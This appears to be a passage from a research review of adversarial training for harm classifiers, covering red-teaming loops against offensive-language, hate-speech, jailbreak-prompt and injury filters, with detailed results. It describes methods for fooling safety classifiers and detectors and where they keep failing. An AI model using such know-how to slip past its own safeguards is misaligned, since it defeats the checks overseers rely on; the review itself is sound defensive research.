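| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round one | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round two | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
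| Adversarial, round three | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| All adversarial rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The zeros follow from the collection rule. A message entered the round-two data only if both A0 and A1 had marked it safe, so neither can catch any of the offensive messages in that round's test set. The same applies to A0 and A2 in round three, so A2's zero there doesn't show that it was a bad classifier.

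A1's score of 32.1 on the round-three messages is more informative. All 100 offensive messages in that test set had fooled A2, but A1 caught 22 of them. Retraining therefore lost some detections while adding others, although part of this may be chance, since two classifiers trained on the same data will also disagree about borderline messages. Running A1 alongside A2 would have caught those 22 but also raised some extra false alarms.

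The same score also gives the fairest comparison between adversarial and ordinary training data. A1 and S1 had trained on the same number of new messages, and neither had trained on the round-three messages, which weren't chosen for fooling either model. A1 caught 22 of the 100, S1 caught 7, and S3, with three times as much new data as S1, caught 8. Training on failures from round one helped against attempts made two rounds later, but A1 still missed most of those attempts.

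The larger gap between A3 and S3, 67.6 against 41.8 on all adversarial rounds, is less conclusive because A3 had trained on other messages from each of the three rounds and S3 had trained on none. The team never ran another round of single messages to test A3 against attempts aimed at it.

A3 also flagged messages more readily than S3. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that A3 flagged about 82 of the 2,700 harmless chat messages in the test set, compared with 26 for S3. It caught 275 of the 300 ordinary offensive messages, against S3's 256, so its lower F1 (83.7 against 88.0) is due entirely to false alarms. False alarms also explain the decline on Wikipedia comments, where recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1% between A0 and A3 but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. Lowering S3's threshold would have narrowed its gap with A3 on the adversarial messages, but probably not closed it.

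### Four rounds of hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran a larger version of the loop for hate speech, defined as abuse aimed at characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or gender. They hired twenty trained annotators to write both hateful and harmless entries, so the loop collected false alarms as well as misses. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. Researchers still test moderation models on this dataset, as in *To Jev or Not?* (2026).

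The first classifier, M1, was a language model trained on about 469,000 entries from eleven public datasets. Annotators attacked M1 in round one, M2 in round two, and so on, with each new classifier trained on the data from all earlier rounds. The instructions changed each round. In round one, annotators used their own ideas. In round two, they received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, such as rhetorical questions and hate expressed in positive words. In round three, they drew on real hateful content online, and in round four, each annotator focused on an assigned target group.

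From round two onwards, annotators created half the entries by editing the other half just enough to reverse each label. For instance, they negated an attack or redirected it from an ethnic group to the local council. A classifier that relies on a few suspicious words will label both versions the same way and get one of them wrong. Training on the pairs therefore pushes it to learn what changes the label, which should help with new wording.

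Unlike Dinan and colleagues, the team kept entries that had failed to fool the classifier. Its error rate can therefore be compared across rounds.

| Round | Classifier attacked | All entries it got wrong | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | M1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| Two | M2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| Three | M3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| Four | M4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

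The paper's text swaps the last two columns, giving 64.6% as the error rate for hateful entries, but its table has them in the order shown here. The totals confirm that the table is right. With round one's 7,197 hateful and 3,960 harmless entries, the table's order gives the overall error rate of 54.7%, while the swapped order would give 59.1%.

The overall error rate halved, but the miss rate fell from 49.2% in round one to 29.7% in round two, rose to 35.1% in round three and ended at 31.7%. All the net improvement after round two therefore came from fewer false alarms. The fall in misses between rounds one and two is also hard to interpret, because the rates after round one appear to include the edited entries, which annotators wrote without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

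Some types of hate remained much harder to detect than others.

| Type of hate | Entries in all rounds | Missed in round two | Round three | Round four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 606 | 18.4% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| Dehumanisation | 906 | 25.5% | 27.9% | 21.1% |
| Derogation (explicit attacks and insults) | 9,907 | 28.7% | 29.2% | 26.9% |
| Animosity (implicit or subtle abuse) | 3,439 | 40.1% | 53.8% | 44.5% |
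| Support for hateful people, groups or events | 207 | 53.8% | 59.6% | 49.2% |

Annotators wrote more examples of animosity as the study went on, which accounts for most of the apparent rise in miss rates. If every round had kept round two's mix of types, the miss rates for rounds two, three and four would have been about 30%, 32% and 29%, which is still almost no improvement.

### Harder attacks or a stalled classifier?

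Vidgen and colleagues argue that error rates understate the models' progress, because the annotators became more skilled and wrote harder entries. Testing every model on the same entries can separate the models' improvement from the increase in difficulty. Measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries, M1 and M2 both scored 61 on the round-four test set, M3 scored 75 and M4 scored 76.

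The paper's claim about round three is therefore right. M3 was a much better classifier than M2, yet annotators got a larger share of hateful entries past it, so their entries must have become harder or its mistakes must have shifted from false alarms towards misses. But the classifier also improved little after M3. M4 scored only about one point higher than M3 on the round-two and round-four test sets, and one point lower on the round-three set.

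Nearly all of the progress on later attacks came from round two. Adding the round-one entries raised the score on round one's own test set from 45 to 90 but did not raise the score on the round-four test set. A classifier trained only on round-two data, about 8,000 entries, scored 75 on the round-four test set, nearly as high as M4, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. Round two was the first to include edited pairs and the list of weaknesses, but the study did not test them separately, so it's unclear which helped.

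The team also tried giving newer data more weight by repeating it in the training set. For M3, 100 copies of the round-two data worked best. For M4, they tried up to 200 copies of the round-three data, but a single copy worked best, so more exposure to the latest failures evidently did not help. Four rounds may still be too few to tell a lasting plateau from a temporary one, and a later study of a different language task ran twenty.

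### From 60% to 95% on HateCheck

The study's most impressive result is on HateCheck, the test suite that Luz de Araujo and Roth used for their held-out experiments. M1 got 60% of the cases right and M4 got 95%. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed the suite after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. It tests 29 functions, of which 18 are expressions of hate and 11 are harmless contrasts, such as quoting a hateful statement to condemn it.

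The suite is difficult because of the contrasts. The best of the four models that Röttger and colleagues tested, Google's Perspective, got 90% of the hateful cases right but only 48% of the harmless ones. It got 4% right on negated hate, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die. About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have beaten M1. M4 did much better than that, getting 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones right.

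Vidgen and colleagues caution that HateCheck is not fully independent of the training data, because the weaknesses it tests resemble those they listed for annotators in round two. They also found that 21 entries matched once they ignored capitals and punctuation, though there were no exact duplicates.

M2 got 91% of the hateful cases and 67% of the harmless ones right, or about 84% overall. Its training data predates the list, so the list can't explain the rise from 60% to 84%, but it may have contributed to the rise from 84% to 95%. M2 did worse than M1 on the harmless cases, so part of its gain came from flagging more cases.

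A good result also shows only that the classifier lacks the faults the suite tests for. HateCheck leaves out humour and other cases where people disagree about what counts as hateful. M4's 95% is therefore consistent with its missing 31.7% of the hateful entries in round four, where annotators were free to look for other faults.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) retested the four released classifiers on HateCheck and several other datasets. Macro F1 on HateCheck rose from 62 for the first classifier to 95 for the fourth, but it rose only from 61 to 65 on a set of implicit hate speech and from 70 to 71 on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal.

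### What brought the failures back

Dinan and colleagues changed the task after their third round. Workers now had to continue a conversation with an offensive message that A3 would classify as safe. In one example, a person says they love to read, and the worker replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The reply is insulting only in context, and A3 had been trained on single messages.

Workers could score up to five points per session. Their average had fallen from 4.56 in round one to 1.6 in round three, but now rose to 2.89. The reversal may have been larger, because according to another table in the paper, 77% of messages passed both A0 and A3, slightly more than had passed A0 in round one. Retraining on 3,000 such replies gave an F1 of 66 when the classifier was given the conversation, and 59 when it was given only the reply. Some of the problem was therefore missing context, which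 more examples alone can't fix.

Emoji had a similar effect on hate speech classifiers. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued the 2020 study for three more rounds in which every entry had to contain an emoji, starting with a newer language model trained on all the earlier data. The share of entries that fooled the classifier rose by 35 percentage points to over 60%, higher than in the first round of the 2020 study. The classifier had learned to recognise the harm in words but often missed it in emoji. It got only 33% of test sentences right when an emoji stood for the target group, compared with about 99% when the same sentences used words.

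One round of retraining on about 2,000 entries cut the error rate by 24 points and raised F1 on the emoji test sets from 49 to 77, with almost no loss on plain text. The next round cut the error rate by only one more point, leaving it well above a third, and did not improve F1. As in the 2020 study, nearly all the benefit came from the first relevant batch of failures.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested new words, using 341 pairs of sentences in which one version replaced a word with a recent coinage of the same meaning. The first of the four classifiers from the 2020 study labelled the two sentences differently in 3.5% of the pairs, and the fourth did so in 6.5%. The difference is only about ten pairs, but there is no sign that the extra rounds made the classifier more stable. Macro F1 on these sentences fell from 65 to 57.

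A classifier can also do worse when the test entries come from new authors. In round two, Vidgen and colleagues first tested on entries by the same annotators whose work was in the training data, and the scores were high. When they held out some annotators' work, performance "dropped substantially", evidently because a classifier can learn the habits of ten people as well as the harm they were writing about. They then took about half of each test set from annotators who were absent from the training data.

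The paper gives no figure for that drop, but other scores suggest its rough size. M3 scored 85 on the round-two development set, where all the annotators were familiar, and 77 on the test set. Some of that gap probably reflects harder test entries, because M1, which had never trained on the annotators' work, also scored nearly seven points lower on the test set. Still, if a developer with a small red team has the same few people write both the attacks and the test, the test will overstate how well the classifier handles attacks by strangers.

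### Automated loops in 2026

Programs can now write the attacks, so further rounds take less human effort. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) applied this to a detector of malicious prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot break its rules. A language model wrote new attacks based on old ones, and the ones the detector missed became the starting point for the next iteration. The team retrained the detector after five and ten iterations and tested it on 1,000 prompts they had kept out of this process.

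Training on the detector's mistakes raised accuracy from 82% to about 93% or 94% after five iterations, and accuracy was almost the same after ten. A control that generated new attacks without collecting failures was still at 81% after five iterations but reached 93% after ten. Another control that only reworded the attacks, also without collecting failures, reached 94% after five. Training on mistakes therefore improved accuracy faster than generating new attacks, but was no better than rewording them.

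Most of the improvement was on harmless prompts. The original detector passed 70% of them, and the best retrained versions passed about 90%. The original already caught 93% to 98% of attacks in each category, so there was little room for improvement there. When the team disguised the test prompts by rewording and reformatting them, some retrained detectors missed more attacks than the original. In one category the miss rate rose from under 2% to about 12%, though the original achieved its low rate partly by flagging 72% of disguised harmless prompts.

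The study tested the new attacks' evasiveness only against the original detector, so its results do not show how a retrained detector would fare against a search aimed at it. The original detector caught 96% of the attacks at the start. With the most aggressive method, it caught 37% after one iteration and 32% after ten, so the automated search made most of its gains in the first iteration.

*RvB* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, because its attacking and defending systems took turns for four rounds. The defending classifier went from stopping 0% of attacks to stopping 45% in the last round, with few false alarms. Later versions also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, which rules out the kind of forgetting seen in A2, at least on average. However, the defender had already had a chance to respond to those attacks.

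### How novel were the attacks?

These experiments mainly tested new wording. Dinan and colleagues used a single definition of offensiveness throughout, and the way people expressed it changed between rounds. Kirk and colleagues replaced words with pictures but kept the same kinds of target. Chen and colleagues drew their test prompts from the same collection as the prompts that started the loop, which meant that much of their test involved little novelty.

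HateCheck is also less novel for M4 than its separate origin suggests. All seven of its target groups are among the ten most frequent targets in the dataset that Vidgen and colleagues collected. HateCheck therefore tested M4 on new sentences about familiar groups, whereas Luz de Araujo and Roth deliberately held groups out of training.

Some of the annotators' entries were probably new kinds of harm when written, because annotators could target any vulnerable group and had guidance to vary their targets. But the study did not report error rates for groups or types that were missing from earlier rounds. The closest evidence is the classifiers' high miss rate on support for hateful people, groups or events, a type with only 145 labelled examples in rounds two and three. Scarcity alone can't explain the high rate, since threats were also fairly rare and the classifiers missed far fewer of them.

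None of the studies tested a classifier on a new category of harm. The annotators who attacked M4 wrote only hate speech or harmless text, as the definition required, so their four rounds don't show whether M4 would flag a scam or a request for dangerous instructions.

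## Does training on hard examples help on inputs nobody wrote to fool a model?

Most people who write something harmful are not thinking about a classifier. Training on messages that fooled earlier versions could therefore make a classifier better at stopping people who try to evade it, but no better, or even worse, at catching harmful messages from everyone else. The most careful experiments on this test language understanding, not harm detection. In most, a model answers questions about a passage or judges whether one statement follows from another. They use loops that closely resemble those in the offensive-language and hate-speech studies, but only some of the lessons apply to harm detection.

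### Why a model's failures are a skewed sample

Suppose half of all harmful messages are threats and half are veiled insults, and a classifier misses 2% of the threats and 40% of the insults. The messages it misses then include 20 insults for every threat. A successor trained only on those messages would get very few examples of threats, even though threats are half of the harmful messages it has to catch. A classifier with different weaknesses would produce a different mix.

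Wrong labels also build up among the failures, because a good classifier will usually disagree with them. Suppose writers mislabel 2% of their examples and the classifier "fails" on all of these. If it also fails on 20% of the correctly labelled examples, about 9% of the collected failures have wrong labels. If retraining cuts that 20% to 5%, the share with wrong labels rises to 29%. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove more generally that if the share of inputs with random labels exceeds the error rate that training can otherwise reach, those inputs come to make up a substantial part of the training data.

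The writers' habits, which affected results in the hate-speech study, are another source of skew. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) covers three datasets written by crowdworkers. On one of them, a BERT model recognised the five most productive authors from their questions alone, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. On another, OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by authors absent from the training data than on a random split of the same size. Results on the two datasets other than OpenBookQA were mixed, with a drop in about half the tests.

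The unseen authors might simply have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one productive author at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that author's questions into the training set. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the rest of the author's questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model's unfamiliarity with the author's habits had caused much of the difficulty. On the largest dataset, which had about 400,000 examples by 380 people, accuracy hardly changed. The problem is therefore probably worst when a few people write most of a small dataset. In an adversarial loop, writers also have a reason to repeat any trick that works.

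### One round with randomly assigned writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised trial of adversarial data collection. The 741 crowdworkers read the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, wrote five questions about each, and marked the answers in the text. One group earned a bonus for every question that BERT answered wrongly, a second earned it for fooling ELECTRA, a newer model, and a third saw no model. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, systematic differences between the groups' questions must come from the task, not the people.

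The team made two training sets from the BERT group's questions. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, and the other was a random sample of all the group's questions. A third set came from the group with no model. Each set contained about 11,300 questions, with the same number for each passage. The team built similar sets for ELECTRA and trained three models on every set, ten times each.

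The table shows how RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored after training on each of the first three sets. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The last two rows cover the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 collection that includes questions about news, trivia, textbooks and biomedicine.

| Test questions | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a sample of the BERT group's questions | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT |
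|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Written to fool BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| Written to fool BiDAF, an older model | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| DROP, from MRQA | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Average of the other eleven MRQA datasets | 45.7 | 43.0 | 38.3 |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's scores on other adversarial questions by 6 to 10 points. It lowered RoBERTa's scores on eleven of the twelve MRQA datasets, by about 7 points on average. The exception was DROP, which also consists of adversarially collected questions. BERT itself did significantly better on nine of the twelve datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead, by more than 10 points on six of them.

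Most of RoBERTa's loss came from keeping only the successful questions. Training on the random sample of the BERT group's questions gave almost the same gains on adversarial questions, but the average loss on the eleven datasets was under 3 points. This is likely in part because the successful questions were less varied. In held-out sets of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 from the BERT group's sample and 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so few questions about them fooled it. Mislabelled answers may also have contributed to the loss, because other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

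The team also tested adding the failures to existing data, as developers normally do. RoBERTa averaged 47.4 on the eleven datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the ordinary questions raised this to 48.4, but adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.1. BERT started from a much lower average, 21.3, and improved with either addition, to 30.1 with the questions that had fooled it and to 36.8 with the ordinary ones. Adding failures can therefore help a model, but less than adding the same number of ordinary examples would.

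### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few to show what adversarial collection can do. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. To make many rounds affordable, they used only ten passages from old books.

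Three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 statements per round for twenty rounds. The first group saw no model, the second tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and the third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. At least three other people checked each label, and the team kept statements that passed even if they had failed to fool the model. This left about 7,000 to 7,700 statements per group.

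The team trained a RoBERTa model on each group's statements. To test the models, eight researchers had written 1,000 statements about the same ten passages without a model to fool, and the team removed 21 that crowdworkers found too difficult or unclear. The model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate after each of the first four rounds, but then levelled off while the other two kept improving. After twenty rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool the updated model scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the ordinary-statement model scored about 79%. The model trained on statements written to fool the fixed model scored between the two, and differed significantly from both.

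Individual crowdworkers averaged 93.2% on the same test. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, although the early plateau suggests that more ordinary statements would not have closed the gap.

Part of the advantage might come from tailoring the data to one model, so Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a model that none of the writers had seen. ALBERT scored 83.1% when trained on the ordinary statements, 84.6% when trained on those aimed at the fixed model and 85.8% when trained on those aimed at the updated one. The three datasets ranked in the same order as before, but the best now led to only about 16% fewer errors than the ordinary data.

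### Can more rounds explain the different results?

Kaushik and colleagues ran one round and found that ordinary data was better for most purposes. This is consistent with the longer study, in which ordinary data did better for the first four rounds.

Updating the model probably explains part of the later reversal. A writer can use the same weakness in a fixed model for twenty rounds, but has to find a new one to earn the bonus once retraining has repaired the first. Consistent with this, statements aimed at the updated model were the least alike, and their sentences grew more complex from round to round, while the other groups' sentences did not. But the data aimed at the fixed model also beat ordinary data in the end, so updating can't explain all of the reversal. The longer study also checked every label and kept the unsuccessful attempts, which should both reduce the skew.

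The studies also differed in how densely their data covered the subject. The longer study ended with about 700 training statements per passage, whereas the question-answering study's BERT sets had about three questions per passage. Theoretical work suggests that this could matter. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) derived that developers should keep hard examples when data is abundant and easy ones when it is scarce. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves an extreme version of this rule for a simple linear classifier. With 40 input features and 4,000 labelled examples, it is best to keep only the 80 examples closest to the boundary between the classes.

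That result may explain why the lead changed after four rounds, but it assumes that the labels are perfect, that the developer already knows almost exactly where the boundary lies, and that the test inputs come from the same source as the full training set. In an adversarial loop, people write new examples instead of choosing from a complete pool, and nobody knows the true boundary between harmful and harmless text.

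Steady progress over many rounds isn't guaranteed in theory either. Shirali and colleagues studied an idealised loop in which annotators find all of a classifier's errors each round. If training can always bring the error down to 5%, a majority vote among the classifiers from three rounds brings it down to the order of 0.25%. Further rounds need not improve on that, because later classifiers can get wrong what earlier ones got right. In simulations on images and on language inference, the error also stopped falling before it reached zero. The twenty-round experiment doesn't contradict this, since the theory allows for lucky sequences that keep improving, and Wallace and colleagues stopped at twenty because progress had begun to level off.

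The two studies differ most in what they tested. The MRQA questions came from many other sources, but Wallace and colleagues' 1,000 statements were about the same ten passages as the training data. When they tried two existing test sets with other passages, all three final models did about as well as the model they had started from, so twenty rounds brought no measurable benefit or harm beyond the ten passages. The study therefore shows that a long loop can cover a small, fixed subject better than ordinary collection does, but not that extra rounds would have reversed the losses on MRQA.

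A loop that covered 10,000 passages with the same density of data would need 7 million statements. A safety classifier has to cover far more than ten subjects, and its developers don't have a complete list of them.

### Removing easy examples instead of collecting hard ones

Developers can also make existing data harder by removing the examples that a weak model gets right. This is called adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced one version, AFLite, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. In their language experiments it worked as follows:

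1. Train a large model on a tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the model to convert every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. For each split, train a simple linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, up to a fixed number, but none that score below a set threshold.
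5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples, until the data is small enough or too few examples score above the threshold.

The idea is that an example a simple classifier reliably gets right probably contains a clue that gives away the answer. Such clues are common in SNLI, a large inference dataset whose task is to say how one sentence relates to another. A RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence still got 72% of the answers right.

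Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI from 550,000 examples down to 182,000 and compared models trained on the filtered set, the full set and a random third. The clearest gains were on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shared words or similar sentence structure. Accuracy on its three parts rose from 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% with the full data to 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% with the filtered data. The random third did worse than the full data on all three, so the smaller dataset size can't explain the gains. But the team used only HANS cases in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. A model that always answered "does not follow" would have scored 100%, so some of the improvement may come from a general shift towards that answer, much as lowering a safety classifier's threshold raises its recall.

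Results on other tests were weaker. On seven groups of diagnostic and stress-test questions, training on the filtered data changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. Adversarial NLI consists of three rounds of examples that people wrote to fool models. Training on the filtered data first gave gains of 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points after further training on each round's own examples. Filtering the training data lowered an image classifier's score on a set of unusual photographs from 20.6% to 10.4%, though a random sample of the same size gave only 8.5%.

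Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that filtering can remove every example of a skill the filtering model already has, so the remaining data over-represents that model's weaknesses. Their argument is about test sets, where a new model can score well by making different errors from the old one, because the test contains few examples that would expose them, but it also applies to training. If a filter correctly classifies every threat in a harm dataset and removes them all, a successor trained only on the rest has no labelled threats to learn from. Le Bras and colleagues accept that their method may discard examples that are easy for good reasons. On a more heavily filtered version of SNLI, human accuracy fell from 88% to 78%, which suggests that a larger share of the remaining examples were ambiguous or mislabelled.

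Later work supports the worry about losing easy cases. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. They trained seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most on levels close to the one in the training data. Models trained on the hardest questions often gained nothing on easy ones, and sometimes did worse on them than before training. The difficulty ratings did not depend on one model's quirks, so the narrowness of hard data is a problem in its own right. However, the training sets were small (the smallest had about 75 questions), and none mixed several levels.

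### How much applies to harm detection?

The same skew should appear in safety data, because a bonus for fooling a classifier also steers writers away from the inputs it handles well. The obvious precautions are to keep ordinary examples and failed attempts to fool the classifier in the training set, as the hate-speech study did, and to check labels carefully.

The sizes of the gains and losses probably won't carry over to safety classifiers. Reading comprehension doesn't involve finding a rare class in mostly harmless traffic, where a small rise in false alarms can outweigh a large gain in recall. Safety classifiers also face real opponents, so a gain on adversarial inputs matters more for them than for a question-answering model. Questions from an unfamiliar source are at most comparable to a new kind of harm. None of these experiments changed what counts as a correct answer, so they do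 not show what happens with a new category.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested filtering on 86,000 tweets, of which 32,000 were hateful or abusive. RoBERTa trained on the third of the training data that AFLite kept had an F1 of 91.9, slightly below the 92.2 it had when trained on a random third. It also wrongly flagged more of the harmless tweets that mentioned a minority group, 11.3% compared with 9.3%. Every model did poorly on messages from Dinan and colleagues' study, which contain almost no swear words, and filtering did not help.

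A different filter, which kept the tweets a model remained least confident about during training, did better. It raised F1 to 92.6 and cut the false alarm rate on mentions of minorities to 6.3%, but the resulting classifier was no better at catching subtle abuse.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the cues that give away the label in language-understanding data are mostly accidents of how people wrote the examples, whereas those in toxic-language data reflect how people treat one another. Swearing, for instance, often does accompany abuse, so a classifier that ignores it loses useful information. People also disagree more about what is toxic, so more of the hard examples have doubtful labels. In the same study, automatically correcting the labels of 954 tweets in African American English cut the false-alarm rate on that dialect from 16.8% to 12.7%, a bigger reduction than any of the filters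 achieved.

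## What happened when the aim was a classifier that almost never misses?

The hate-speech and offensive-language classifiers described earlier still missed many attacks after three or four rounds. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, chose a simpler task and tried to build a classifier that almost never missed. They wanted this reliability because they expected AI systems to work in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of three rounds of attacks and retraining.

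### A filter for injuries in stories

The project used a language model that continues fan fiction. The model takes three sentences of a story and generates a fourth, and a separate classifier scores how likely the fourth is to introduce an injury. If the score is above the threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another, up to 100 times. The project treated an injury that the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

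An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a cut or a bruise. Illness, death and injuries that were only implied also counted. The team chose this task because people without special training can recognise a failure and a small model can perform acceptably. Their classifier had 304 million parameters.

The team first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each with three sentences and a continuation. The snippets contained more violence than usual because the team had searched for signs of it, such as the word "sliced" near a word for a weapon. They then collected three kinds of adversarial data.

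| Training data | Snippets | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Initial stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Reworded by a language model | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten by contractors with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets and could submit each one when its score fell below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 reworded the contractors' snippets, and the team kept the versions that the classifier passed. In the third, contractors edited existing injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements that would lower the score. The contractors were supposed to submit only injurious snippets, but labellers marked just 46% of the first set and 62% of the third as injurious, an early sign that many of the attacks were borderline.

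The team trained a new version after each round. To keep the training set the same size, they removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so the last version trained on about 11% adversarial data.

### A very low threshold and its price

The team looked for the lowest threshold that would not make the stories noticeably worse. Contractors chose the better of two continuations, and the team used these choices to estimate the quality of the filtered stories at each threshold. It chose thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being injurious. Raters still preferred the filtered continuations about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

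At these thresholds the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. They rejected more than half of the sentences the system generated in use, because violent scenes need more attempts before a sentence passes. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the system usually finds another sentence. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that such a cautious threshold would probably be a bigger drawback on tasks with fewer acceptable answers.

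A classifier this strict would be unworkable for most moderation. The team's test set of ordinary stories contained 2,447 injurious snippets and about 97,600 harmless ones. The last version rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones, or nearly 24,000, so only about 9% of its flags were correct. By comparison, the first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Redwood's miss rates show what a classifier can achieve when false alarms matter little, so they aren't comparable with those of classifiers that have to let nearly all harmless text through.

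### What three rounds of attacks added

To measure robustness, the team asked contractors to attack all four versions and recorded how long each successful attack took. The team randomly assigned contractors to a version each day without telling them which one. Other people checked that the submitted snippets were injurious. A smaller experiment measured attacks without the tool.

| | Baseline | After all three rounds |
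|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious snippets missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Training on attacks doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure with the tool and slightly more than doubled it without, although the second estimate is rough (the 95% interval for the 44 minutes runs from 31 to 67). Redwood Research estimated that 13 minutes of a contractor's time cost about $8, so finding a failure in the last version with the tool cost around $16. That is a real improvement, but $16 is a small obstacle to anyone determined to get something past the filter.

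The attacks also showed that the remaining failures were mostly old gaps that no round of retraining had closed, rather than new ones. Later versions caught most of the snippets that earlier ones had missed, and most of the snippets that got past the last version also got past its predecessors. This is a better result than in the offensive-language study, where A1 caught 22 of 100 messages that its successor missed.

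On ordinary stories, the extra data made no visible difference. The version trained after the first round missed 3 injurious snippets, and the other three versions missed 2 each. These misses involved only four different snippets, and the researchers judged just one of them clearly injurious. Only the last version caught that one, but it missed a vague remark that a character "didn't look so good" at an earlier meeting. Two or three misses are too few to show even a large improvement. But the team also compared the versions at higher thresholds, where all of them missed more, and still found no meaningful difference.

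The baseline classifier already almost never missed, so ordinary training and the low threshold account for nearly all of the reliability. About 2.5% of the unfiltered sentences introduced an injury, and the baseline filter reduced this to an estimated 0.003%. After three rounds of attacks, the estimate was 0.002%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The adversarial data at least did not make the classifier worse, unlike the questions that lowered RoBERTa's scores in the question-answering trial. Those questions made up about a third of the training set. Here almost nine tenths of the snippets came from the initial stories, which probably kept the classifier's performance on those stories from falling.

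Even the ordinary test drew on a narrow range of stories. The researchers had trained the story generator on only the first part of an alphabetically ordered fan fiction archive, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider dominated its training text. Ziegler agreed with Filan that the test might therefore cover only particular kinds of injury. None of the tests involved a new category of harm. The attacks mostly used new wording, with perhaps some new kinds of injury.

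### Borderline and flagrant failures

The average time to find a failure depends on what counts as one. Many of the failures the contractors found were borderline. In one, a character who has just slit a throat remarks that someone else made it look easy "yesterday", which implies an earlier killing without describing it. When two people labelled the same adversarial snippet, they disagreed 10.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for ordinary snippets. Because of a miscommunication, the test labels also had no "unsure" option, so labellers had to call doubtful cases either injurious or harmless.

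The failures seemed to become milder as the classifier improved, though the evidence is weak. One researcher rated the severity and clarity of only ten snippets per version, without knowing which version they had fooled, and gave somewhat lower ratings to those that fooled later versions. The worst of the ten that fooled the baseline mentioned the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst of the ten that fooled the last version only implied that a character's father had died at some point. If the contractors had to settle for milder injuries, the doubling in time may understate how much harder it had become to find serious failures.

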